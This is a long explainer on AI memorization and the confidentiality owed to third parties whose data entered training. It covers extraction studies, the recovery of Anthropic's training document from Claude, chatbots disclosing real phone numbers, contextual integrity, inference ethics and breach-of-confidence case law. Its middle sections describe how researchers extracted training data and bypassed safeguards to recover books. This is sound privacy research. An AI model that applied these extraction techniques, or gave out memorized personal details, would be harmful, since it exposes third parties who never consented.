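# What an AI Model Owes Third Parties Whose Confidential Information It Absorbed

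## How confidential information gets into a model and comes out again

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on enormous amounts of text, most of it copied from the web. Some of that text comes from leaked databases, private messages and official files that list people's home addresses. A model can store pieces of this material and later repeat them to anyone who asks.

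Those exposed in this way are usually third parties, meaning people or organisations that the information concerns or belongs to and that are neither the model's users nor its developer. They have no agreement with the developer and no promise from the model. Whether anyone still owes them confidentiality is partly a question of ethics and partly one of privacy law. It also depends on what happens to text during training, because a system can output the same phone number whether it stored the number, looked it up or made it up.

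### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, and current models have far more. Anything a model retains from training is in its weights, not in separate documents that an engineer could open and edit. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

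Pretraining is the long first stage that sets the model's weights. The training software feeds the model a passage, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this mostly produces general abilities, such as grammar and a broad stock of facts. The software isn't instructed to store the original text, but training favours whatever reduces prediction error, and the model can predict some strings only by memorizing them. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) gives an example. After "Mary had a little", a model will assign nearly all the probability to "lamb". But if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might predict "wombat" instead.

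A phone number is an extreme case of the same thing. The probability that a model outputs a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on what came before:

P(y₁…yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Memorization is the storing of training text in a model's weights closely enough that the model can reproduce it, exactly or nearly so. For example, the rules of language don't determine which digit comes next in a person's phone number. If each digit is one token, a model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each digit about one chance in ten, so any particular ten-digit number has about one chance in ten billion. A model whose weights encode that number might give each correct digit a probability of 95%, and it would then produce the full number about 60% of the time. Extraction means getting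 a model to output memorized text by using prompts chosen for that purpose.

Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage of training on smaller, selected material. It turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. One part is supervised learning, which applies the next-token procedure to example conversations. Another is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Businesses also fine-tune existing models on their own records. Fine-tuning can train a model not to output text that is still stored in its weights, and further fine-tuning can make the model output that text again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) showed this with copyrighted books.

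### Why some texts stick

Repetition in the training data is the best documented cause of memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys research in which memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and models seldom memorize rare text. In one comparison, models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained after the duplicates were removed. So a leaked file posted on a single forum may leave no usable trace in the weights, whereas a file copied by a hundred sites probably leaves one.

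Larger models also tend to memorize more. Carlini reports an experiment in which the largest GPT-2 memorized ten times as much as a version with 124 million weights, and Xiong and colleagues list several later studies that found the same trend.

Xiong and colleagues also warn about distinctive strings such as names, web addresses and uncommon phrases, especially when a model's vocabulary treats the string as a single token. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, King and Saade (2026) make a similar point about uncommon data and add that models are more likely to memorize what they see late in training. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so a company's private records are more exposed there than they would be in the middle of pretraining. Data used in reinforcement learning seems to be less exposed. In a study of code-writing models that Xiong and colleagues describe,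 the models retained text memorized during fine-tuning through the reinforcement learning that followed, but memorized little of the data used in the reinforcement learning itself.

These findings are in some tension, since a private person's details are distinctive but usually rare. The GPT-2 results suggest how both can hold. Many of the personal details that came out of that model appeared in only one training document, but usually several times within it. A single web page may be enough if it repeats a phone number in the header, footer and contact box.

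### The routes in

Developers copy web pages in bulk, along with any confidential information that has leaked onto them. King and Saade note that researchers have found US Social Security numbers and datasets from security breaches in some training data. It is hard to say how much of this material is in the newest models, because developers rarely disclose their sources and outsiders have to infer them from what the models reproduce. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for example, about 61% of the book passages recovered from commercial models were missing from two very large collections of web text, but 80 of the 81 books tested appear in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. The most likely explanation is that the models were trained on complete pirated copies. This evidence is about books, but it shows that material can enter a model from sources that had no right to hold it.

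Other material was publicly available from the start. Courts and agencies publish files that contain addresses, clubs put membership lists online, and people forget what they posted fifteen years ago. King and Saade describe the loss here as one of obscurity, because anyone could have found the information but few people ever would have. Failed redactions are similar. If a clerk draws a black box over a name in a PDF but leaves the text underneath, software that converts the file to plain text for training copies the name, even though a human reader sees only the box.

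Developers also buy. King and Saade list data brokers and licensing deals, such as Google's with the discussion site Reddit, among the sources.

Confidential information can also enter a model through users' chats. According to King and Saade, six major US developers use customers' chats for further training by default, at least two major chatbots offer no way to opt out, and the material can include uploaded documents and photographs. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contract workers who review conversations to improve Meta's chatbots had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Those users chose to type in their own details, but someone who pastes in a colleague's medical letter to get help with a reply makes that choice for the colleague.

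The last route is through the example conversations and behavioural guidelines that developers write and train their models on. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models reproduce such material verbatim or nearly verbatim. The finding covers only models whose developers publish their later training data, because the output has to be checked against that data.

### What researchers have got out

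*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, released in December 2020 and published in 2021, made the problem widely known. A team from Google, OpenAI, Apple and several universities generated a very large amount of text with GPT-2, used differences in confidence between two models to pick out passages that looked memorized, and checked 1,800 candidates by hand. More than 600 were memorized. According to Carlini, these included news headlines, log messages, computer code and personal contact details, among them one person's full name, phone number, email address and street address. The team chose a model trained only on public web pages to limit the harm from the experiment, and it asked the people concerned for permission before referring to their details in print.

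Earlier researchers verified only six hundred memorized passages from GPT-2 because they checked them by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, put the verified share at about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. They instead searched the training sets of nine open models automatically, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. In a billion tokens of output from each model, they found between several hundred thousand and a few million distinct memorized strings. A much longer run on one model with six billion weights produced over 30 million. Larger models leaked more. Earlier work had found that many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given the preceding words. Nasr and colleagues also recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for $200, although it had at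 first appeared to memorize almost nothing because its fine-tuning hid the memorized text without removing it.

Commercial models still had the problem two years later. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any. They got 4% from GPT-4.1, and most of their attempts on other books yielded under 10%.

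Harry Potter, though, has been copied far more often than a private phone number. The evidence that models memorize personal details is thinner, and some of it suggests that they don't. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, suspected that many reported leaks were really pattern completion. If a prompt contains "Maria Jensen" and a company's web domain, a model can produce the right email address without ever having seen it. So they measured each prompt's overlap with the target (the longest string the two share, divided by the target's length) and looked separately at prompts with low overlap. In tests on emails and phone numbers in 32 languages, these prompts produced almost no correct answers. Their largest model completed 118 phone numbers correctly, 0.23% of those tried. In many of the correct completions they inspected, the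 prompt already showed most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

This is a useful correction, but the models were small and old by current standards, with at most 13 billion weights. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, is less reassuring. These models could answer new questions about people whose biographies were in the training data, including questions worded quite differently from the original text. Accuracy was high when the questioner already knew several facts about the person and considerably lower when the questioner had only a name. Together, the studies suggest that a stranger who has only a name will usually get nothing about a private person from the weights, but that a stranger who already knows a good deal has a much better chance if the person's details appeared many times in the training data.

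How can anyone tell a memorized string from one that was merely easy to guess? Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the suspect text with similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as encyclopedia entries written after its training ended. They score each text by the probability the model gives it. With N unseen texts as controls, they compute

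p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text) / (N + 1)

If there are 99 controls and none scores as high, p is 0.01, meaning that an unseen text of the same kind would do that well only one time in a hundred. The comparison changes some results substantially. On Wikipedia passages, one open model correctly completed 7.54% of the ten-token endings it had seen, each about as long as a phone number, and 1.84% of those it had not seen. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false alarms.

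The same method also detected memorization that nobody could exploit. For some books, a 50-token passage counted as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B once its probability exceeded 10⁻²⁷, which is far higher than chance but far too low for the passage ever to appear in practice. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized a passage. Extraction also measures what people can force a model to reveal, not how often the model outputs it in ordinary use.

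### The document Anthropic trained into Claude

The best-known recovery of a confidential text from a commercial model did not involve a third party's information. When Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Opus in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked it for its system message, the developer's instructions that precede every conversation. Models often invent parts of such messages, but *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss noticed a section labelled "soul_overview" in several of the outputs, which looked too specific to be invented. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one dropped parenthetical.

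That is strong evidence, because a model picks its tokens partly at random, so a long invented passage should come out differently on each attempt. Weiss then had several copies of Claude reconstruct the text together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*. They produced a document of about 14,000 tokens that set out the values and priorities Anthropic wanted the model to have. The document was not in the system message, and Weiss concluded that the weights held it in compressed form.

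Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed at the start of December that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were "pretty faithful" to the original. Until Anthropic published its own version, readers of the recovered text could not tell which passages were exact and which Claude had reworded or filled in. Anthropic released the full document as Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). The published text ran to more than 35,000 tokens. The difference in length between the recovered and published texts doesn't show how much Claude got wrong, because Anthropic was still revising the document when Weiss found it.

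In this case the developer was also the confider, the one who first entrusts information to somebody on the understanding that it will go no further. Anthropic wrote the document, chose to train on it, and could publish it once it was out. A patient whose file was used in training would have had none of those options. The case is still technically relevant to such a file, because an ordinary user got one of the most capable models then on sale to reproduce nearly all of a long text from the later stages of its training.

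### Real phone numbers from chatbots

In May 2026 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. CBS News also covered the story in *Privacy concerns grow over AI, phone numbers*. Guo drew on continuing research by doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how chatbots can help someone find personal information (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). A software developer in Israel began receiving customer-service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number.

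In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, although Perplexity gave his username on the messaging service Signal. ChatGPT gave his former address and a number that had been his for many years. Both seem to have come from a PDF of a public-records request that he sent to a US agency in 2016.

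If that is right, the chatbot retrieved the number by searching the web, finding a document and copying from it. The number need not have been in the model's weights, and any other model with the same search tool and the same willingness to share it could have done the same. It would help to take down the PDF, but not to retrain the model. Retrieval can also return a real number for the wrong person. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one that belonged to a different man of the same name.

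The GPT-2 study demonstrated recall. The details came from the model's weights, so it would have produced them without an internet connection. Taking down the original page does not prevent recall.

A model can infer a confidential fact even if no copy of it exists anywhere, and an inferred fact can be as true and as damaging as a leaked one. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) defines inference as drawing conclusions about a user that the user's input does not directly state. It gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has told it nothing about her health, her position at work or how she gets on with her manager, but a model can plausibly guess all three. Models can also infer facts about people who are not in the conversation. King and Saade mention identifying the person behind pseudonymous posts and guessing someone's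 sexual orientation. In a more mundane example, Luo and colleagues' models assembled email addresses from a name and a company.

Invention is the strangest of the four, because the output is false but still harms a real person. It may be what happened to Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer whose story *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no deja de recomendar* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) told in November. Between August and October, he received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses. An angry customer of an online pharmacy wanted a refund and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, listed his number as the pharmacy's. Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike and an order of mangoes. A woman asked about an intimate medical treatment, with her name and photograph attached, so the error exposed her as well. Most of the enquiries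 Fernando could trace came from Gemini Flash, and one came from ChatGPT.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that experts consulted by the Spanish newspaper *El País* disagreed about the cause. Fernando, the engineer, has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought it possible that the number had once appeared on commercial pages and entered the training data from there. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggested that the models may have made it up, since the digits they produce are not perfectly random and some combinations recur. Google also pointed to a possible hallucination, meaning something a model invents. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

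A model could have invented the number. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with a 6 or a 7, so there are at most 200 million of them in a country with tens of millions of lines, and a made-up number has a fair chance of being in use. The variety of businesses also counts against the models having simply memorized one previous owner's number. On the other hand, it would be quite a coincidence for models from two different companies to invent the same nine digits. If the number once appeared on a directory page or a website template for many small firms, that would explain both the variety of businesses and the match between models, but nobody has produced such a page. Repetition is much weaker evidence of memorization here than in Weiss's case, because a tendency to produce certain digits could lead a model to repeat a short number but not pages of prose.

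The comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose could in principle show whether the models recall Fernando's number or invent it, by checking whether they give it a higher probability than similar numbers that never appeared online. Ahmed and colleagues could not make this comparison because they used the public interfaces of four commercial systems and could not see the models' internal probabilities. Petrini says that European data protection law lets Fernando ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number, but the companies have something to remove only if the models recall it. If the models invent it, the weights contain no record of him, and only blocking the output would stop the calls.

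## What makes information confidential

Fernando's phone number was never a secret, because other people needed it to call him. He still had good reason to object when strangers got it from a chatbot. "Secret", "private" and "confidential" mean different things, though people use them loosely for complaints like his. A third party may have a claim under one of them but not the others.

### Secrecy, privacy, confidentiality and trade secrets

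Information is secret when someone deliberately keeps it from others. A mushroom picker who tells nobody about a good spot in the woods has a secret, even though the information isn't personal, nobody has confided it to anyone, and it is worth little money.

Privacy concerns people and the information about them. Some philosophers say it protects a person's control over that information, and others say it limits other people's access to it. A person can lose privacy without losing a secret. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, describe a program called Creepy, which mapped the location data attached to photos that people had posted online. Anyone could have looked up a single photo, but the clusters on the map showed where a person lived and worked.

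Confidentiality is a duty not to share or use information that somebody has entrusted to the holder or plainly means to restrict. The chapter *Privacy and Confidentiality* in a bioethics textbook describes the medical version as an obligation not to spread patients' private information without their permission. So privacy belongs to the person the information concerns, while confidentiality binds whoever holds it. The information doesn't have to be personal or even secret. For example, a football club's lawyer may have to keep quiet about the club's planning dispute even after the local newspaper has reported it.

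A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It must therefore be kept secret to some degree, though hundreds of employees may know it, but it need not be private or confidential. An inventor who works alone and has told nobody her recipe for a new glue has a trade secret, but nobody owes her confidentiality yet, and the recipe reveals nothing about her life. An organisation's secrets can also have nothing to do with privacy. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, argues that a state may be entitled to secrecy even without a right to privacy.

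### A phone number, a patient record and a process specification

Three invented cases show how the concepts apply to language models. In each, a model has memorized a text and will repeat it to anyone who asks in the right way.

A woman gives her mobile number to a choir, and the choir puts its membership list online. Her number isn't secret and has no commercial value to her, so her claim is mainly about privacy. She also has a modest claim of confidentiality against the choir, because she gave it the number so that other members could reach her.

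Hackers break into a clinic and post its files, including a man's record with his epilepsy diagnosis and his doctor's notes. Privacy and confidentiality both cover this record, which was also secret from nearly everyone before the break-in. The man is the confider, and the clinic is the party he trusted.

An employee leaks a manufacturer's process specification, which gives the exact temperatures and timings for hardening a metal part. The specification is a trade secret, and the employee broke a duty of confidentiality by leaking it. The leak doesn't affect anyone's privacy unless the document names people.

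### Contextual integrity

Whether the information in these texts should be shared depends on who would receive it, so sorting it by type into sensitive and harmless isn't enough. The patient wants his doctor to have the diagnosis, and the woman doesn't want every stranger to have her phone number. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, accounts for both facts with her theory of contextual integrity. Under her theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. By settings, Nissenbaum means broad areas of social life, such as healthcare, education and commerce, each with its own roles, purposes and values.

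Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, list five things that must be specified before a flow of information can be judged: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"), such as with the subject's consent. They criticize OpenAI and the face-recognition company Clearview AI for leaving some of these out. Both companies have defended their data collection by saying that the data is publicly available, which describes the data but not who receives it or on what terms.

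Changing the elements of the clinic patient's case one at a time shows how each affects whether people would object to sharing his diagnosis. At the start, he is both sender and subject: he tells his doctor that he has epilepsy so that she can treat him, on the understanding that she tells nobody else. If his previous doctor sends her the diagnosis instead, only the sender has changed, and few people would object. If the previous doctor sends it to the patient's insurer, the recipient has changed too, and the answer depends on whether the insurer needs it to approve the treatment. Even if it does, most patients would object if the insurer then asked for the same diagnosis to raise the premium, which changes only the terms. They would also object if the doctor answered the request for treatment approval with notes about the patient's marriage, which changes the type of information. If the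 doctor instead sent the epilepsy diagnosis of the patient's brother, which she had recorded as family history, the subject would be the brother, who had agreed to nothing.

A model can pass on confidential information without doing anything wrong. For example, a hospital's AI records assistant may give a patient's diagnosis to the doctor treating them. Giving it to a stranger would break the hospital's norms, even if the stranger promised to be discreet.

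Norms can be bad, and a flow of information that breaks one may be an improvement. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, explain that under contextual integrity, someone assessing a new flow compares it with the established one at three levels: who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness and democracy, and whether the new flow helps or hinders the purposes of the setting. A model that gives strangers medical records hinders the purposes of medical care, because patients who expect it will tell their doctors less. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn against treating the law as the norm. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but can still violate the stranger's privacy.

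Contextual integrity is less helpful for the process specification, because the leaked information isn't about a person. The leak does have a sender, a recipient and terms, but the manufacturer's complaint is about lost commercial value.

### Does a chatbot have a setting?

The main objection to using this account for language models is that a general-purpose assistant isn't used in one fixed setting, so it has no settled norms to follow. The same model may help one user write a poem and answer the next user's question about a rash. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers used to build a system for one application and could choose privacy rules to suit it, but general-purpose models have no such fixed context.

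Experts disagree about how much damage this does. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a March 2026 workshop in Valencia, where thirty specialists discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks across several services. One view was that contextual integrity has to be abandoned, because agents don't yet operate in a space with well-defined norms. Others thought the idea was sound and only its application had to change.

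The best reply is that the relevant norms come from the setting where the information was first shared. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, follows Nissenbaum in holding that this setting determines who else may have the information, in what form, and what they may do with it. The patient disclosed his epilepsy in a clinic. A clinic's norms rule out telling strangers, whether the chatbot was writing a poem or discussing seizures when a stranger asked.

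Evidence that models judge such norms unreliably doesn't show that the norms are missing. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents surrounded by other agents that disclose personal details become more likely to treat such details as shareable. That is a serious practical problem, but the agents could be mistaken about the norms, just as a new clerk in an office full of gossips could wrongly conclude that everyone's medical history may be shared.

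The reply is weaker for the phone number. Clinical notes are usually recognizable, but a phone number in a model's weights may have come from a choir's membership list or from an advertisement for a plumber who wants strangers to call. When the origin is unclear, the three-level comparison still gives some guidance. If a model gives out the woman's number, she gains nothing and may get unwanted calls, while people with a good reason to reach her can usually go through the choir. That supports caution with numbers that seem to belong to private individuals, but it is a judgement about likely harms, and a model that follows it will sometimes withhold a number that a plumber has advertised.

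Ganesh and colleagues would rather restore the missing context by deploying models separately for separate uses, such as healthcare. That makes sense for the information they are writing about, which users type into prompts. It would help the clinic patient less, because every application built on the same trained model would start with his record in its weights.

### Facts that nobody disclosed

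A model could expose the patient without having been trained on his record. Suppose the clinic's files never leaked, but he has written online about giving up driving and about the side effects of a new medicine, and a model infers that he has epilepsy. He didn't confide this to anyone online, and no document in the training data states it. The inference still threatens his privacy, and it may reveal something he was keeping secret. A duty of confidentiality is harder to establish, and would have to rest on the fact that he plainly wouldn't want strangers to know. The manufacturer has even less protection, because trade secret law generally gives it no claim if an engineer works out the hardening temperatures by examining a part bought in a shop.

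Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* describes how language models can infer sensitive attributes from text that looks harmless, and cites a 2024 study that demonstrated this for identifying details. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent can also learn from what people ask it to do. For example, someone who often asks it to read messages aloud may reveal poor eyesight.

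Engelmann and Nissenbaum are more sceptical, calling the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything" badly supported. In one well-known study they criticise, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, then correlated the results with the colours in the workers' social media photos. A clinician would treat such a questionnaire as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews and a medical history. Another model predicted from faces alone whether people were Democrats or Republicans, with 72% accuracy, where guessing would get about half right if the two groups were equal in size. These were specialised systems, and today's language models have much more information to use when they read someone's posts. But rare conditions are hard to infer even for a good model. If one person in a hundred has a condition, and a model is right about 90% of those who have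 it and 90% of those who don't, then out of 1,000 people it correctly identifies 9 and wrongly identifies 99. A stranger who asked about one of those 108 people would get a false answer about 92% of the time.

When the inference is correct, the hard question is whether the person gave up any claim by publishing the clues. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people who make something public waive their right to privacy over it, even if they do so by accident. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally, just as a driver who leaves the keys in a car hasn't given the car away. They extend this to inference with the example of Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research. She doesn't know that a specialist can detect a rare disorder in it. A researcher named Brian detects the disorder and tells the newspapers.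 On Thomson's view, he has violated no right to privacy. Rumbold and Wilson think he has, because Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her illness.

Without limits, their view would forbid much ordinary thinking about other people. So they restrict the duty to information that someone has reason to think was once private and that its subject would have wanted to keep private. Under this limit, Brian may tell people the colour of Annabel's eyes. They also allow that other moral considerations can outweigh the right. Their real-world example is Samaritans Radar, a web app that a British suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of the people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. The charity maintained that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but after protests it withdrew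 the app within nine days.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. He calls this the Inference Principle. If Smith tells a doctor that he is on dialysis, the doctor may conclude that Smith's kidneys have failed, whether or not Smith realised he was revealing it. Mainz also doubts that waivers must be intentional, because if consent is an act of communication, people can communicate more than they meant to. He adds that Rumbold and Wilson's position has an awkward consequence. If Tim knows that he can't help inferring how people vote from the trucks they drive, and that his neighbour Jones wants to keep his vote private, Tim would have at least some obligation to look away when Jones drives up.

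That consequence does seem absurd, and Mainz has the stronger argument about what people may conclude in their own heads. But Brian went to the newspapers. One can agree that Tim may look at the truck and still object if he puts up a poster about Jones's politics. Mainz also holds that people who waive their right over some information waive it over whatever follows from that information. If so, the poster wouldn't violate Jones's right to privacy, but the truck example doesn't support this broader claim. Even philosophers who reject a right to privacy altogether can object to disclosure. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* denies that anyone has a right against others' acquiring information, but accepts that there can be rights against particular ways of getting it and using it, and telling a stranger a named man's probable diagnosis is a way of using it.

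The Inference Principle does not justify conclusions drawn from the hacked clinic's files either, since it covers only legitimately obtained information. For conclusions drawn from legitimately obtained information, Engelmann and Nissenbaum suggest regulating who receives information and on what terms, because rules about sensitive types of data fail once a model can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Their approach would let a doctor ask a model what a patient's symptoms suggest, but would weigh against a model speculating about a named man's health for someone he has never met.

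### Whom the reasons for confidentiality reach

A developer whose model memorized the patient's record had no relationship with him. Whether the developer owes him anything depends on why confidentiality matters. The philosopher Sissela Bok's *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983) gives four grounds for it: people's autonomy over personal information, respect for the relationships in which they share it, the pledge of silence, and the usefulness of confidentiality to society. Bok was writing mainly about professionals such as doctors, lawyers and priests, but we can ask whether each ground also applies to an outsider.

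One reason to keep information confidential is a person's autonomy over their personal information, which matters no matter who reveals it. A patient's interest in deciding who knows about his epilepsy is the same whether his clinic or a chatbot reveals it. A woman has a similar interest in her phone number, though a weaker one, since less depends on it. A manufacturer has no personal life to control, so autonomy is not a reason to keep its information confidential.

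Respect for relationships applies less directly to outsiders. An outsider can't betray the trust between a patient and his doctor because the outsider was never part of it. But an outsider can still damage that trust, as someone might by opening their letters. A developer therefore has a reason not to interfere with the relationship, but doesn't take on a doctor's duties.

The social usefulness of confidentiality depends on what people expect to happen to their information. Patients who fear exposure may put off seeing a doctor, and they hardly care who would expose them. Manufacturers can share specifications with employees and suppliers more freely if a leak doesn't make those specifications available to every competitor. Social usefulness is therefore a reason for outsiders to respect confidentiality in all three cases. But one disclosure by one model probably changes few people's behaviour,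 and consequences can also favour disclosure. The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* notes that the public may resent professional secrecy that seems to interfere with its right to know.

The clinic promised the patient discretion, and the manufacturer's employee accepted a duty of silence, but the developer promised nothing to the patient or the manufacturer. Its promises to its own users don't cover them, because neither is a user. If the developer owes them confidentiality in the strict sense, and not only some respect for privacy or property, the duty has to come from something other than a promise. Courts have usually based such duties on notice, which means knowing, or having reason to know, that the information is confidential.

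## How someone who promised nothing can be bound to keep a secret

People acquire many duties without promising anything. Someone who finds a wallet on a bus has no agreement with its owner but still may not spend the money. A similar argument applies to confidential information. It has four premises:

1. Someone entrusted the information to another person in confidence, or plainly meant to restrict it.
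2. Whoever holds the information now has notice of this.
3. Disclosing or using the information would wrong the confider, or whoever meant to restrict it.
4. Receiving the information innocently does not give the holder permission to disclose or use it later.

If all four are true, the holder has a duty to keep the secret even though they promised nothing. A good enough reason can still outweigh the duty, just as it can outweigh a promise.

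This argument doesn't let two people silence everybody else by private agreement. If a manufacturer and its employee agree to keep the hardening temperatures secret, their agreement generally doesn't restrict a stranger who never signed it. A stranger who finds the same temperatures by experiment may publish them. The argument applies only to someone who got the temperatures through the leak and has reason to know it.

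Courts and professional bodies accept something close to this argument, though that doesn't prove it sound. They have had to apply it to particular people, and have found that some had no duty to keep the secret.

### From a business meeting to a dropped diary

In 1967 Marco Coco spent about three months discussing his moped design with a British manufacturer, without ever signing a contract. After the talks broke down, the company brought out its own moped with a piston that Coco had designed, and he sued for breach of confidence. The judge, Megarry, set out in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1968) what someone in Coco's position normally has to show. The information must have "the necessary quality of confidence about it". The recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty of confidence, and then used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who supplied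 it.

Common knowledge fails the first of these tests, even if someone passes it on in strict confidence. But a very simple idea can pass, and so can a design made entirely from familiar parts, because the combination may be new. Megarry doubted that courts should protect "trivial tittle-tattle", however confidential.

Coco had handed over his drawings himself, so the company was in the position of the clinic, not of a stranger who finds the clinic's files online. The leading English case on strangers is *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1988. Lawyers call it *Spycatcher*, after the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5. Wright owed the government a lifelong duty not to disclose what he had learned there. The newspapers that printed his material had not agreed to keep it secret,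 but the court held that a third party who has information and knows it is confidential also owes a duty not to disclose it. *The Sunday Times* had bought the right from Wright's Australian publisher to print extracts, and it ran the first one two days before the book came out in the United States. The court held that the paper had to hand over its profits from that extract.

One of the judges, Lord Goff, stated the principle more broadly. A duty of confidence arises when confidential information reaches someone who has notice that it is confidential, or who has agreed that it is, so that it would be just to stop that person from disclosing it. He wanted this to cover two examples popular with law teachers. In one, an electric fan blows an obviously confidential document out of a window and into a crowded street. In the other, a passer-by picks up a private diary that somebody has dropped.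 Nobody confided in the passer-by or broke a promise. The passer-by has a duty only because the diary is confidential and they can see that it is.

Those examples were hypothetical, but a later case involved a real diary. An employee of Prince Charles breached her contract by supplying copies of his private travel journals to the *Mail on Sunday* through an intermediary. The newspaper had promised the prince nothing, but according to Swan Turton's *Privacy rights of public figures upheld*, the Court of Appeal upheld a judgment against it for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. By 2004, English courts had already begun to protect private information even without an earlier relationship of confidence.

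The clinic patient's record is much like the diary, since a reader can tell at once what it is and that the patient didn't mean strangers to read it. The process specification is closer to Wright's memoirs, because an insider broke a duty by releasing it. The woman's phone number fits less well, because nobody who came across it on its own would call it obviously confidential. Lord Goff excluded useless and trivial information from the duty, but the number isn't useless or necessarily trivial, since someone could harass her with the number alone.

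### Why the Spycatcher injunction ended

The government also asked for a court order to stop the newspapers from printing any more of Wright's material. It lost because people in Britain could by then easily get copies of the book from abroad. The House of Lords held that worldwide publication had destroyed the secrecy of the contents, so an order would not prevent any further damage.

Lord Goff rejected the government's argument against this result, though he called it formidable. The government argued that Wright could not cancel his own duty by breaking it, and that as long as he still had a duty, so did anyone who knowingly printed what he had leaked. A nightwatchman who burns down the building he is paid to guard may have to compensate the owner, but he no longer has a duty to guard the building. In the same way, Wright could owe compensation for destroying the secret, but Lord Goff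 could not see how Wright could still have a duty to keep it.

On this view, the duty depends on whether the information is still confidential, not on whether someone behaved badly in releasing it. Lord Goff defined the public domain by how accessible information is in all the circumstances. The contents of a bestseller are clearly in the public domain, but a hacked medical file on an obscure forum is a much harder case, and so is a fact that was obscure until a chatbot began repeating it.

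### What the recipient has to know

To decide whether the duty applied, Megarry asked whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was being given in confidence. He thought a recipient would have great difficulty denying this where a business had supplied valuable information for a joint project. Lord Goff used the word "notice" to avoid deciding how far actual knowledge was necessary, but he counted people who deliberately ignore the obvious as knowing.

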